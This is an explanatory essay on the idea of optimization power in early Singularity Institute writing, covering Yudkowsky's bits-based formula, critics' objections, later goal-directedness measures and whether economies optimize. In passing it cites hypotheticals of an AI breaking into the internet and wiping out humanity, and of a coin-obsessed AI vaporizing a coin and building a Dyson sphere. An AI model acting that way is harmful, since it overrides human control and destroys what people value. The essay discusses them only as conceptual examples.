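# Optimization power in early Singularity Institute writing: a general concept and a single-machine account of danger

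## What is an optimization process, and why did the Singularity Institute use the term?

An optimization process is anything that reliably produces outcomes that rank high in some ordering from worse to better and would be very improbable without it. An engineer designing a car is an optimization process. So is natural selection, which produced rabbits and beavers although nobody planned them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was using the term by early 2004. He applied it to evolution, human minds and the superhuman machine that the institute hoped to build safely.

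The definition doesn't require a single agent, and it covers natural selection, which has no centre or planner. Yet the institute's account of how AI could cause a catastrophe came to focus on one machine with one set of goals. Whether the concept led the institute to that account or fit poorly with it depends on what the term meant and what Yudkowsky wanted it for.

### The institute and its aim

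The Singularity Institute was a non-profit corporation. By 2013 it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) under that name. The "singularity" in the older name goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would soon far surpass human intelligence. He called this an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute's purpose was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from such an explosion.

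It meant to do this by building the machine itself, or at least by working out how someone could build it safely. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for AI systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He assumed that such systems might surpass human intelligence very quickly, partly through recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly uses its abilities to improve those same abilities. A safety design that works only while the AI is unintelligent or believes something false would therefore fail in the long run.

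### Two examples and some definitions

Yudkowsky's stock example of optimization was a Toyota Corolla. In *Optimization* (2008), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that the car contains something like 10²⁹ atoms and that almost none of the ways of arranging them would produce even a wheeled wagon. Shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always leave a car that still ran but could not cool its passengers. Calling these other arrangements worse requires a preference ordering, which ranks possible outcomes from worse to better. Relative to a driver's ordering, very few arrangements do as well as the Corolla or better, and the engineer found one of them. The Corolla is therefore optimized, even though it is not optimal, since faster and safer cars exist.

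In natural selection, no mind holds the ordering, so an observer infers it from what the process tends to produce, which is organisms that copy themselves more efficiently than their rivals. Mutations arise by chance, but the useful ones leave more copies and so accumulate over many generations. Yudkowsky noted that popular audiences often took his car example for the creationist argument that shaking a box of atoms never produces a rabbit. He answered that the creationists are right about the box but overlook selection.

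The engineer is an agent, meaning something that takes in its situation and chooses actions for their results. Natural selection is not an agent, but it still meets the definition of an optimization process. The concept is therefore substrate-neutral, since it depends on what a process achieves and not on what the process is made of or how many parts it has. Yudkowsky also proposed measuring this achievement in bits.

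*Optimization* supplies a working test for what counts as an optimization process, since the term would be useless if it covered anything with results. It makes sense to regard a process as optimizing when its goals are a better guide to what will happen than its internal details are. For example, someone playing chess against IBM's Deep Blue can predict that the computer will win far more easily than they can predict its moves or the final position. By contrast, predicting where the balls on a billiard table will stop normally requires working through the collisions.

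Yudkowsky defined intelligence more narrowly, as *efficient* optimization, meaning the power of a process divided by the resources it consumes. Evolution does badly by that standard. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, another of his 2008 posts, he observed that natural selection takes hundreds of generations to do anything, while a human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

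He also deliberately chose "process" over "optimizer". A reader of *Optimization* objected that a car designer's results depend as much on the surrounding society as on the designer. Yudkowsky replied that he spoke of processes for that reason, and also to cover natural selection. He said that a nuclear power plant takes more than one crew of humans, "it takes an economy and a history of science". So he knew that optimization can be spread over many people and years, though he made the point in a reply to a comment and not in the post.

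### Where the term came from

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) still contrasted evolution, which he called "an unintelligent process", with the humans who would design an AI. Evolution has no foresight, so each part of a complex organ must be useful before the next can evolve. A human designer can change several parts at once and plan for a use that is years away. In the same paper he criticized what he called physics envy, the hope that one simple principle would explain all of intelligence. This conflicts less than it may seem with his later enthusiasm for a single general concept, because "optimization process" describes what a system accomplishes and leaves open how many mechanisms it needs.

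A forerunner of the concept appeared that September on SL4, a mailing list for discussion of the singularity. In *Rationality, intelligence, evolution*, Yudkowsky (2002) proposed the phrase "nonaccidental achievement" for any physical process that develops toward a goal state with some regularity across different kinds of system. Reproduction qualifies because it explains much of the structure of widely different organisms, but nothing comparable is true of the dynamics of stars. He reserved "intelligence" for systems that produce such achievements by using an internal model of reality. This account contains nearly all of the later scheme except its name, with evolution and humans under one heading and minds as a special case.

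The term was in use by 4 January 2004, when Yudkowsky and Perry Metzger argued on the same list about whether Darwinian competition would continue among superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky thought it would not, and called intelligence "a vastly faster optimization process", a remark that survives as a quotation in Metzger (2004), *Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*. Metzger replied that evolution does not require genes, and that companies, societies and investment strategies also evolve. A critic was therefore suggesting that institutions belong in the comparison at about the time the institute started using the phrase.

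Four months later the term became prominent in the institute's own plans. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a safe superhuman AI should act, roughly, on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In a "misleading terminology alert" near the top, Yudkowsky warned that he would keep writing "Artificial Intelligence", though "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. His announcement of the essay, *Update to Friendly AI theory* (Yudkowsky, 2004), described its subject as an "ultrapowerful superintelligent recursively self-improving optimization process" that the institute might get running. "Really Powerful Optimization Process" caught on to some extent, and Bill Hibbard, who had been pressing the institute to support government regulation of AI, abbreviated it to RPOP in his *SIAI CV critique*.

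Yudkowsky described how he arrived at the idea in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a September 2008 post. He had been thinking about two cases, evolution and human intelligence, and wrote that having only two leads one to imagine a dichotomy. The third case came from a science-fiction story he never finished. Its plot depended on a physical effect, neither evolved nor intelligent, that constrained a certain event to happen and thereby constrained the earlier events that led to it. He then generalized from the three cases to "a process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

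Yudkowsky warned in the same post that he was unsure of the order of events in this account, and even of the year. The mailing-list message of September 2002 also shows that he had already put evolution and humans in one category, though he later remembered seeing them only as opposites at that time. The story device probably added a case with no history of trial and error and no internal model, which left the narrowing of outcomes as the only thing all three had in common.

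### What the term was for

The LessWrong Wiki, which belongs to the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's posts, has an entry called *Really powerful optimization process*. It explains that the term is an alternative to "artificial intelligence", which "can have anthropomorphic connotations" and so lead people to imagine a person. This worry predates the term. *Creating Friendly AI* already had a chapter called "Beyond Anthropomorphism", with sections arguing that selfishness is an evolved trait and that a political rebellion by AIs is an absurd idea. But as late as May 2003, in a reply to Hibbard's criticisms, Yudkowsky could still describe a true Friendly AI as "a real mind". With the new term, he could make the case against humanlike AI without using the word "mind".

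The fullest statement of that case is Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, drafted by 31 August 2006 and published in 2008 in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. He argued that humans evolved to predict other humans by imagining themselves in the other's place. This works because humans resemble one another, but it fails for any other kind of optimization process. The eighteenth-century theologian William Paley inferred from the intricate order of living things that a mind had designed them. Darwin showed that a mindless process could produce that order. Even then, many biologists kept asking what they would do in evolution's position, and got wrong answers until the late 1960s, when George Williams and others began to correct the habit.

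Evolution therefore served as an existence proof that something could design eyes and wings, and plainly have power over the world, without love, resentment or boredom. This means that the ability to produce brilliant designs is not enough to show that something must be like us.

Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a map. A tiny circle in one corner holds all human minds, and a slightly larger one holds all minds that biology has produced. The rest of the map is minds in general. The whole map sits within a larger space of optimization processes, which also includes evolution, a process that is not a mind. Two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. He reused the map in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, where he compared the term "AI" to a word for everything that is not a duck. On this view, AIs do not form a natural class, so a question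 about what "AIs" will want has no answer.

He also cited an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil (1996). People who said that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once still described him as being in one place, doing one task after another, when they retold stories about him. A second group heard the stories with a superintelligent computer called Uncomp in God's role and made the same kind of mistake, though less often. This is decent evidence that people picture a human even when they believe otherwise. But the mistakes concerned location and attention, while Yudkowsky's argument depends on people misjudging *motives*. For that he relied on the history of biology and on examples such as pulp magazine covers, where insect-like monsters carry off human women as if they shared human ideas of attractiveness.

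The existence proof shows that powerful design can come from something unlike a person, but not that a particular AI, built by human engineers for human purposes, must be unlike a person. Yudkowsky did not need the stronger claim. He concluded in the chapter that nobody should expect friendliness from an optimization process in general, and that the task was to choose a particular process whose good effects someone could demonstrate.

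The term also blocked an opposite inference, made by people who took comfort in the belief that a machine could not be "really intelligent". In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky imagined such a machine producing a sequence of actions that breaks into the internet, builds molecular nanotechnology and wipes out humanity. He wrote that whatever one calls it, "you are still dead". For questions of global harm or benefit, only the machine's power to steer events matters.

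Yudkowsky still distinguished evolution from intelligence. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he complained that it drove him "up the wall" when people lumped the two together as "evolutionary", since only intelligence looks ahead. In late 2007 he had written a series of posts on natural selection that emphasized the differences, and the 2008 posts built on that series.

### An approximation, and an objection to it

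Neither example fits the definition perfectly. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* concedes that neither humans nor evolution has a consistent one. Calling them optimization processes is an approximation that describes the kind of work they do without claiming that they do it perfectly. Evolution can even go in circles, with one variant of a gene beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first. Yudkowsky wrote in *Optimization* that one cannot interpret the system as optimizing while this lasts. He had already made the concession about humans in June 2004, when he told the mailing list that people "don't run on expected utility at all". The same message, which explained *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, described the Friendly AI as an optimization process.

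A commenter, Roko, thought the concession did not go far enough. In a comment on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he argued that Yudkowsky had slid from "mind" to "optimization process" to "utility maximizer", and that the ease of describing a design mathematically is no reason to build it. As an example of an agent that maximizes nothing, he offered a toy program that alternates between outputting A and B forever. Another commenter pointed out that the program does maximize a utility function, one that assigns 1 to alternating between A and B and 0 to everything else. Roko replied, correctly, that if whole histories may count as outcomes, then every possible agent maximizes something and the description is uninformative. Yudkowsky's best defence here is the prediction test, because a preference ordering made up afterwards to fit whatever happened does not help anyone forecast what comes next.

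The charge of sliding is harder to dismiss. The post generalizes from three cases, two of which have no mind. A few paragraphs later, Yudkowsky describes what he then saw: sensory information coming in, motor instructions going out, and between them a model of the world and a utility function over outcomes. Natural selection has none of these parts. In his reply, Yudkowsky granted that humans "are hacks" and that not all minds optimize well, but he stood by his view: "Still, the insight is the insight."

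## How is optimization power measured, and what does the number leave out?

Optimization power measures, in bits, how unlikely a random draw is to do at least as well as the outcome a process achieved. Yudkowsky sketched the calculation in *Optimization* and devoted a post to it, *Measuring Optimization Power*, on 27 October 2008. The number leaves out the resources used to achieve the result, how much it mattered to anyone else, and who brought it about.

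### The formula and an example

The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose an outcome space, the set of everything that could have happened.
2. Choose a baseline measure, which weights each outcome by how likely it would be without optimization. For a finite set, Yudkowsky suggested simply counting outcomes, which gives them equal weights.
3. Choose a preference ordering over the outcomes.
4. Add up the weights of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, and divide by the total weight of the space.
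5. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share.

If x* is the actual outcome and m is a baseline measure with a total weight of 1, then

power = −log₂ m{x : x ranks at least as high as x*}

Suppose that 20 genes, each with two versions, determine how a variety of wheat grows. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible varieties, all weighted equally and ranked by yield. If someone produces the variety ranked 8th, eight varieties, including that one, do at least as well. Their share of the total is 8/2²⁰, which is 1/2¹⁷ or one in 131,072, so the optimization power is 17 bits. The best variety would have scored 20 bits. The worst would have scored zero, because every variety does at least as well as the worst.

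The score is 17 bits whether a genetic engineer designed the variety, a committee voted on it gene by gene, or a farmer bred it by saving seed from the best plants.

The score depends heavily on the baseline. If local farmers already grew such good wheat that a random field had a one-in-four chance of holding one of the top eight varieties, the same result would score only 2 bits.

Yudkowsky used logarithms because the improbabilities are usually extreme. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also make scores for independent problems add up, which one reader of the post found awkward. A machine that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states scores 3 bits for solving it once and 6 bits for solving it twice, though it hasn't become any stronger. The reader proposed calling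 this additive score "optimization pressure exerted" and keeping "power" for the score one should expect from the machine.

Bits measure how rare an outcome is and leave out how important it is. Yudkowsky's example was a switch, in an unknown position, that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it into the right position takes one bit. A reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads on its next toss. The AI might vaporize the coin and then build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun, to power an endless search for evidence that the coin still exists. Measured against its goal, the AI has still achieved only about one bit.

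This is a problem for Yudkowsky's claim, in *Optimization*, that the concept of a powerful optimization process is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing AI that could harm or benefit humanity. The AI with the coin would destroy a great deal, but as a side effect that its preference ordering doesn't include. *Measuring Optimization Power* partly addresses this by letting an observer rate a device by its usefulness for some further goal. By that standard, the Dyson sphere is highly optimized, but the score then depends on which of the AI's intermediate achievements the observer counts.

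### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimization, so measuring it requires dividing optimization power, in bits, by the resources used. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a LessWrong repost of his 28 October 2008 essay, gives an alternative, which is to divide by the prior optimization that went into the system.

Suppose the genetic engineer tested 100 varieties of wheat and the farmer grew 100,000. Both achieved 17 bits, but the engineer averaged 0.17 bits per trial and the farmer 0.00017, a thousand times less. Yudkowsky meant this kind of inefficiency when he called evolution stupid by human standards "even though we can't yet build a butterfly".

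Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence was "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" means working on many kinds of problem. In a reply under *Optimization*, he said that this breadth distinguishes human intelligence and natural selection from the AI programs of the day and from nonprimate animals. Deep Blue could beat the world champion at chess but do nothing else. The formula covers only the "optimization" part of the definition, and he gave no method for counting domains.

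In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a follow-up post, Yudkowsky quoted other definitions of intelligence. The AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum define it as the power to find an adequate solution rapidly in what looks like an immense search space, which is close to Yudkowsky's own definition. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, without mentioning the resources used. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran the institute, preferred Yudkowsky's definition because two agents can have the same optimization power without seeming equally intelligent. If both can shape the world equally well but one needs much more computing time, the other seems more intelligent.

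The wheat example shows why cost matters. Someone who grew 100,000 varieties picked at random and kept the best would get one of the top eight a little more than half the time. The farmer's 17 bits are therefore no evidence of anything cleverer than blind search. Someone who grew 100 random varieties would do as well as the engineer about once in 1,300 attempts, so the engineer must have known something about wheat. (Real breeding does better than blind search on larger problems, because each generation starts from the successes of the last.)

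Dividing bits by trials is the wrong way to express this, however, because bits are logarithmic and trials are not. A single blind guess scores about 1.4 bits on average, or 1.4 bits per trial, which would make the guesser roughly eight times as intelligent as the engineer. The division gives sensible answers only when the processes being compared reach the same result. Yudkowsky's alternative wording in *Optimization*, "the same result using equal or fewer resources", avoids this problem.

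A recent biological measure avoids it too. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) defines intelligence as search efficiency, the base-10 logarithm of the resources a random walk uses to reach the goal divided by the resources the organism uses. If blind draws stand in for the random walk, the engineer scores about 3.1, the farmer about 0.1 and a blind searcher zero. This seems to me the better way to combine power and resource use, although it requires estimating how long a random search would take, which is no easier than estimating Yudkowsky's baseline.

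The economist Robin Hanson, who founded Overcoming Bias, rejected the division for another reason. Resources come in many kinds, and output rarely rises in proportion to any of them. He thought Yudkowsky needed a production function, which relates output to each input separately, and would then have to work out which inputs counted as "intelligence". Yudkowsky replied that economists can let markets put prices on inputs and outputs, while an AI has to value them itself.

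A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* added that something is a resource only if an agent could have used it for another goal. Efficiency therefore matters for intermediate goals, but it makes no sense to ask how efficiently an agent pursues all its goals taken together. Counting time alone doesn't help either. When a reader of *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power* suggested bits per second, the objection was that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent.

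### Wealth, brute force and easy problems

Hanson had already made a more basic objection in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*. He said it was unclear how Yudkowsky's concept differed from wealth and power, "which also allow people to achieve apriori unlikely goals". Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits, and that the next day's post would deal with the difference. (Some copies of the discussion omit the commenters' names, but Yudkowsky addressed his reply to "Robin".)

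Another reader gave the example of a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then bring about more of what he wants than Einstein can. He has more optimization power, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Dividing by resources deals with this case only if the password counts as a resource. The number of bits is the same whether money, force or cleverness produced the outcome. Hanson's objection therefore succeeds against optimization power as a measure of intelligence, but not as a measure of influence over events, which is how Yudkowsky used it when he discussed danger.

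Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, pointed out under *Optimization* that if the resources used don't count, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Someone who grew all 1,048,576 varieties of wheat would find the best one and score the full 20 bits. Yudkowsky's distinction between power and intelligence also answers this objection. Brute force is limited in practice too, because the formula applies only to outcomes that a process achieves, so a search that would take longer than the farmer's lifetime scores very little.

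Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised the stronger objection that a tiny target in a gigantic space can be trivial to find if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope leading to the best point, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the structure is misleading. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of finding the point closest to zero, where enlarging the space can raise the score without limit but doesn't make the problem harder.

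In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader whom Yudkowsky addressed as Toby gave a numerical example of this using two tasks. The first is to output 10 million identical bits. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can do it. The second is to output 10 million bits that play as a pleasant song. This is far harder, but success scores lower because many more sequences qualify.

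Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a human sees the short program at once and doesn't notice the work of inventing it. For someone trying sequences at random, with no information except success or failure, that task would be the harder one. He wanted to distinguish between the effort a problem seems to require, the optimization power exerted in solving it, and the intelligence used. Legg was not satisfied, because Yudkowsky had offered the number as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", and simple programs on modest hardware could earn massive scores.

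Legg was right about this. The reply keeps the definition consistent, but it means that scores can't be compared between problems. A score of 17 bits on wheat and one of 17 bits on chess share only the improbability of the outcome. The number can rank outcomes within one space, under one baseline and one ordering.

### Who did the work?

The formula contains an outcome, a baseline measure and an ordering, but no term for the optimizer, the number of its parts or the boundary between it and its surroundings. The wheat scores 17 bits whether one breeder produced it or a thousand farmers who never met. The measure is therefore substrate-neutral, but it can't show how much each part of an optimizer contributed to the result.

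An anonymous reader of *Optimization*, whom Yudkowsky called Will, asked how much of the universe one would have to include in an optimization process before it had a single, definite power. He imagined two identical computers buried on the moon, running the same potentially powerful software. Only one has enough energy within reach to get out, so the two will have very different effects on the future. Will asked whether that energy should count as part of the optimization process. He also asked whether Yudkowsky, if he built a Friendly AI, would be as powerful an optimization process as the AI.

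Yudkowsky came closest to saying where to draw the boundary when he discussed Deep Blue with Legg. He said that Kasparov should be compared with Deep Blue, not with its programmers, who had done their work once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. The programmers, "maybe" together with the economy that had built the hardware, should be compared with natural selection. On this view the analyst chooses the boundary, and each choice gives a different answer.

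Where we draw the boundary around the optimizer affects the measurement through the choice of baseline. Suppose a research station had already narrowed the wheat to the best 1,024 varieties, and the farmer started from a random one of these. Relative to the station's seed, the farmer's result has a share of 8/1,024, which is 7 bits. The station's selection accounts for the other 10. The credit divides neatly because the farmer continued where the station stopped. But suppose two people each hold half of a plan, and neither half is any use alone. Without either person, the result falls back to chance, so each can claim all 17 bits.

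To set a baseline "without optimization", one must decide what to remove from the world. *Meaning and Agency*, a December 2023 post that a reader quoted in a comment on *Optimisation Measures* (2023), argues that this requires being able to say where the agent begins and ends before measuring it. The formula can therefore be used to check an agent someone has already identified, but not to find one.

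Alex Flint took a different approach to the boundary in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations toward a small target set, even when disturbed along the way. The system includes both the optimizer and what it changes, so there is no need to separate them. This definition suits natural selection well. It doesn't settle what deserves credit for the optimization, but it doesn't assume there is an answer.

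### Reading preferences off behaviour

The calculation also needs a preference ordering, and an observer usually has to infer one. Hanson noted under *Optimization* that without some restriction on the possible preferences, "we might explain any behavior as the optimization of some preferences". He added that this didn't seem to be much of a problem in practice.

Yudkowsky's answer was that claiming a system has certain preferences and a certain optimization power is worthwhile only if it shortens the total description of what the observer sees, including the statement of the claim itself. If a coin is tossed 30 times, claiming that a mind wanted the exact sequence that came up would credit it with 30 bits of optimization. But specifying that sequence as the preference also takes 30 bits, so the claim saves nothing. If the same sequence came up on ten later occasions, stating it once would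 save about 300 bits.

Even then, a preference may not be the best explanation. *Measuring Optimization Power* also requires that no better description exist that doesn't mention optimization. If a coin always lands heads, we can say just that, without adding that it wants to. With Deep Blue, knowing the goal lets us predict the result even when we can't predict the moves. Yudkowsky told Hanson that most things worth calling optimizers have preferences that last longer than the period over which people observe them, and that similar things often have similar preferences. It remains an open question whether this holds for groups, whose preferences may be circular.

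The post also claims that the number of bits "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", so that a highly optimized event is strong evidence of an optimizer. One reader showed that this doesn't follow. Suppose any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and the observed outcome scores 10. Chance would do that well only once in 1,024 attempts, but an optimizer would have scored higher, so the outcome is evidence *against* one. The evidence depends on how likely the actual outcome is with an optimizer compared with how likely it is without one. The formula gives only a version of the second probability, the chance of an outcome at least as good as the actual one.

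Later researchers have built the prediction test into separate measures of goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) predicts behaviour from a utility function, using policies that are as random as possible for a given level of expected utility. The score is how much better these predictions match the system's actual choices than uniform guessing does. If the utility function rewards getting a piece of cheese, a system that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably gets it, because the cheese explains the behaviour in both cases. Yudkowsky's formula instead gives a score of zero to a system that reliably reaches the worst outcome.

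*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes an earlier method, by Orseau and colleagues, for calculating the probability that "agent" describes a system better than "device" does. They tested it only in small simulated grids. Such scores still depend on the observer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that they cannot be objective, because they show only how well a formal model fits the system. Yudkowsky had accepted something similar in 2008, when he wrote that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human brain as a machine with moving parts, without needing to mention goals.

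### Later attempts at a better measure

Yudkowsky's formula uses only the order of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the formula with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. The paper then tries to include utilities, suggesting that coming second out of three should count for more when second place is nearly as good as first.

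Optimization power is hard to measure from utilities because a utility function has no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every utility, or doubling them all, doesn't change an agent's choices, so it shouldn't change the measure either. One approach in the post is to measure every utility from the worst outcome, but adding an imaginary outcome that is terrible enough, even with no chance of occurring, can then make the score arbitrarily small.

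It also considers John Wentworth's proposal, which translates utilities into probabilities so that maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing description length. This gives an answer in bits, but the extra bits are just the extra units of utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the bits.

Optimizing power also depends on units in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), where it is a setting the analyst chooses rather than a quantity to measure. At zero, the initial probabilities don't change. As the setting rises, probability moves toward outcomes with higher value, and at high settings nearly all of it is on the best outcome. This is useful for studying what happens as optimization increases without limit. The paper calls this a Boltzmann optimizer, after the formula in physics that weights states exponentially. With exponential weights, doubling every value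 has the same effect as doubling the power, so a power of 10 means nothing until someone fixes the scale of value.

*Optimisation Measures*, the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, asks whether any formula could do better. It lists six formal conditions:

- Small changes in the inputs never make the measure jump.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
- Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
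- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- Choosing between two actions at random scores the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird", and in particular should not just repeat expected utility.

The post proves that a measure meets the first six conditions only if it is expected utility, with the zero set at the default and some choice of unit. The averaging condition requires each outcome to have its own score and an action's score to be the average of its possible outcomes' scores. The condition on higher expected utility then requires the scores to rank all gambles as the utilities do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that two scales that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their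 zero and their unit.

"Impossibility" is therefore a slightly strong word for the result. Some formulas meet all six conditions, such as the gain in expected utility divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. But they add little to expected utility, and the post calls the theorem only "moderately strong evidence" that no formula meeting the six conditions will also meet the seventh.

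Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six. It can jump when two outcomes swap places in the ranking, it does not give zero when expected utility is unchanged, and it can give a worse action a higher score. For example, suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores about 0.58 bits. A gamble with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of 2 but scores about 0.79 bits.

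The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the averaging condition. His measure finds the smallest change to the default probabilities that would have produced an expected utility at least as high as the actual one. An action that changes the world a great deal for a small benefit gets credit only for the small change that would have been enough. This version meets the other five conditions, but it scores only an action's whole range of possible results, not each outcome.

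The theorem is a problem for Yudkowsky's formula only if optimization should be defined in terms of utilities. *Optimisation Measures* acknowledges that Alex Altair has argued for using preference orderings instead. One participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave a reason to prefer orderings. An agent needs utilities because it must choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of a good result and a 60% chance of a better one. Natural selection makes no such choice, since it produces mutations and some of the organisms that carry them die. For a process like that, an ordering may be all there is to measure against.

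## Did the early writing count markets and companies as optimizers?

The early writing counted markets and companies as optimizers only in passing. In his main posts, Yudkowsky names two cases of optimization, natural selection and intelligence. He mentions the economy mostly in comparisons and asides, a few of which treat it as an optimizer. In his one sustained discussion of companies, he argues that they do not evolve, which is a different question from whether they optimize.

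### The economy in the 2008 posts

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, from June 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that one can view "both intelligence and natural selection as special cases of optimization", and he told the history of life with those two as the optimizers. He mentioned the economy twice. His comparisons for how rarely optimizers had improved themselves included "an economy without investment" and a university without language. He also declined, unlike Hanson, to extend the curve of economic growth past the arrival of a self-improving AI.

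Yudkowsky wrote more about science, but he treated it as something brains invented. He separated the structure that does the optimizing from the things it optimizes, and he thought science had only a shallow effect on that structure. In his account, the human brain still did the work and had not changed since the first farmers. He gave no separate place in this history to institutions that let a thousand brains do what none of them could do alone.

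Three months later, in the discussion of *Optimization*, Yudkowsky made his remark that a nuclear power plant takes a whole economy. He was answering a reader who had written that he might be able to put together a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but that on a desert island he would manage a litter, or perhaps a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that "a good deal of extra effort is concentrated at the end of the problem".

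So he did place the economy inside an optimization process, but as one of the things humans needed to produce a power plant. He did not list it as a third kind of optimizer, and in the remark about the end of the problem he gives some of the credit back to the engineers.

Yudkowsky came closer to counting economies as optimizers in October, while arguing with Hanson about how to measure intelligence. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* treats "How smart is a human economy?" as a question that a good measure should let us ask. Market prices express steel and labour in dollars, so we can use them to measure how efficiently a factory uses both. We can't use them to measure how smart the economy is, because the economy sets them itself, and a more powerful system might value the same resources very differently. "A society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations", he wrote. The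 question presupposes that an economy can be more or less intelligent, and on Yudkowsky's definition only an optimization process can be.

The next day he responded to Hanson's challenge to show how a general concept of intelligence would be useful to economists. He suggested that one might speak of something like optimization across a whole economy, meaning the degree to which it has arranged itself in an unusual way that earns a high return on investment. He recognized that his formula assumes a central preference ordering, which an economy lacks, but he thought inflation-adjusted money values would be a good substitute.

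These two sentences are the best evidence that the early writing counted markets as optimizers, but most of the same reply is evidence against this reading. Yudkowsky traced the design of a car back to the designers' skills, the skills to schools, the schools to generations of scholars, and the scholars to human brains built by nearly identical genes. He argued that without the brains there would be no cars. That is true, but there would be no cars without the schools and scholars either, as the example of the man on the desert island shows. The argument shows that brains are necessary, but not that they do all of the optimizing.

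His substitute for a preference ordering works on a small scale. Suppose ten people want three concert tickets, so there are 120 ways to choose who gets them. Rank these outcomes by the total amount the three ticket holders would have been willing to pay. An auction gives the tickets to the three highest bidders, which is the best of the 120 outcomes, so it scores log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. Now rank the outcomes by how much the ticket holders love the music, and suppose the three richest people care about it least. The auction then produces the worst outcome and scores zero. An observer who infers the ordering from what auctions tend to produce will choose the ranking by willingness to pay.

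### Why companies do not evolve

Yudkowsky had discussed companies at length a year earlier, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (November 2007). He was answering Perry Metzger, whom he quoted at the top of the post. Metzger had claimed that there is selection pressure wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky's complaint was that this says nothing about *how much* pressure. To find out, he used an equation named after George Price, which in its simplest form reads

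change in the average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

An organism's relative fitness is its number of offspring divided by the population's average. The covariance between fitness and a trait is the average of fitness times trait, minus the average fitness times the average trait. It is positive when organisms with more of the trait also leave more offspring.

Suppose there are four companies, and the trait is the share of its products each company tests before selling them. Two companies test nothing and score 0, and two test everything and score 1, so the average is 0.5. Companies reproduce by spinning off new ones. The careless companies do this at 0.8 times the average rate and the careful ones at 1.2 times. Multiplying each company's relative rate by its trait gives 0, 0, 1.2 and 1.2, which average 0.6. Subtracting the product of the average relative rate and the average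 trait, 1 × 0.5, leaves a covariance of 0.1. If every spin-off copies its parent exactly, the next generation will test 60% of its products on average.

But spin-offs don't copy their parents exactly. Yudkowsky pointed out that much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, and a chief executive cannot split in two. If a spin-off inherits only half of its parent's difference from the average, the careful companies' spin-offs test 75% of their products and the careless companies' spin-offs test 25%. The new average is 0.55, so the change is only 0.05.

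If half of any difference disappears in each generation, only a sixteenth is left after four. Even if selection added another 0.1 each generation, the average would never rise more than 0.1 above its starting point, because at that level the loss would equal the gain. With exact copying and the same spin-off rates, about 98% of companies would be careful after ten generations.

Because the equation uses relative fitness, it also leaves out anything that helps all competitors equally. Yudkowsky's example was a gene that saves a whole species from extinction. The gene doesn't become more common as a result, because members of the species without it are saved too. Similarly, a company whose lobbying rescues its entire industry gains no advantage over its rivals.

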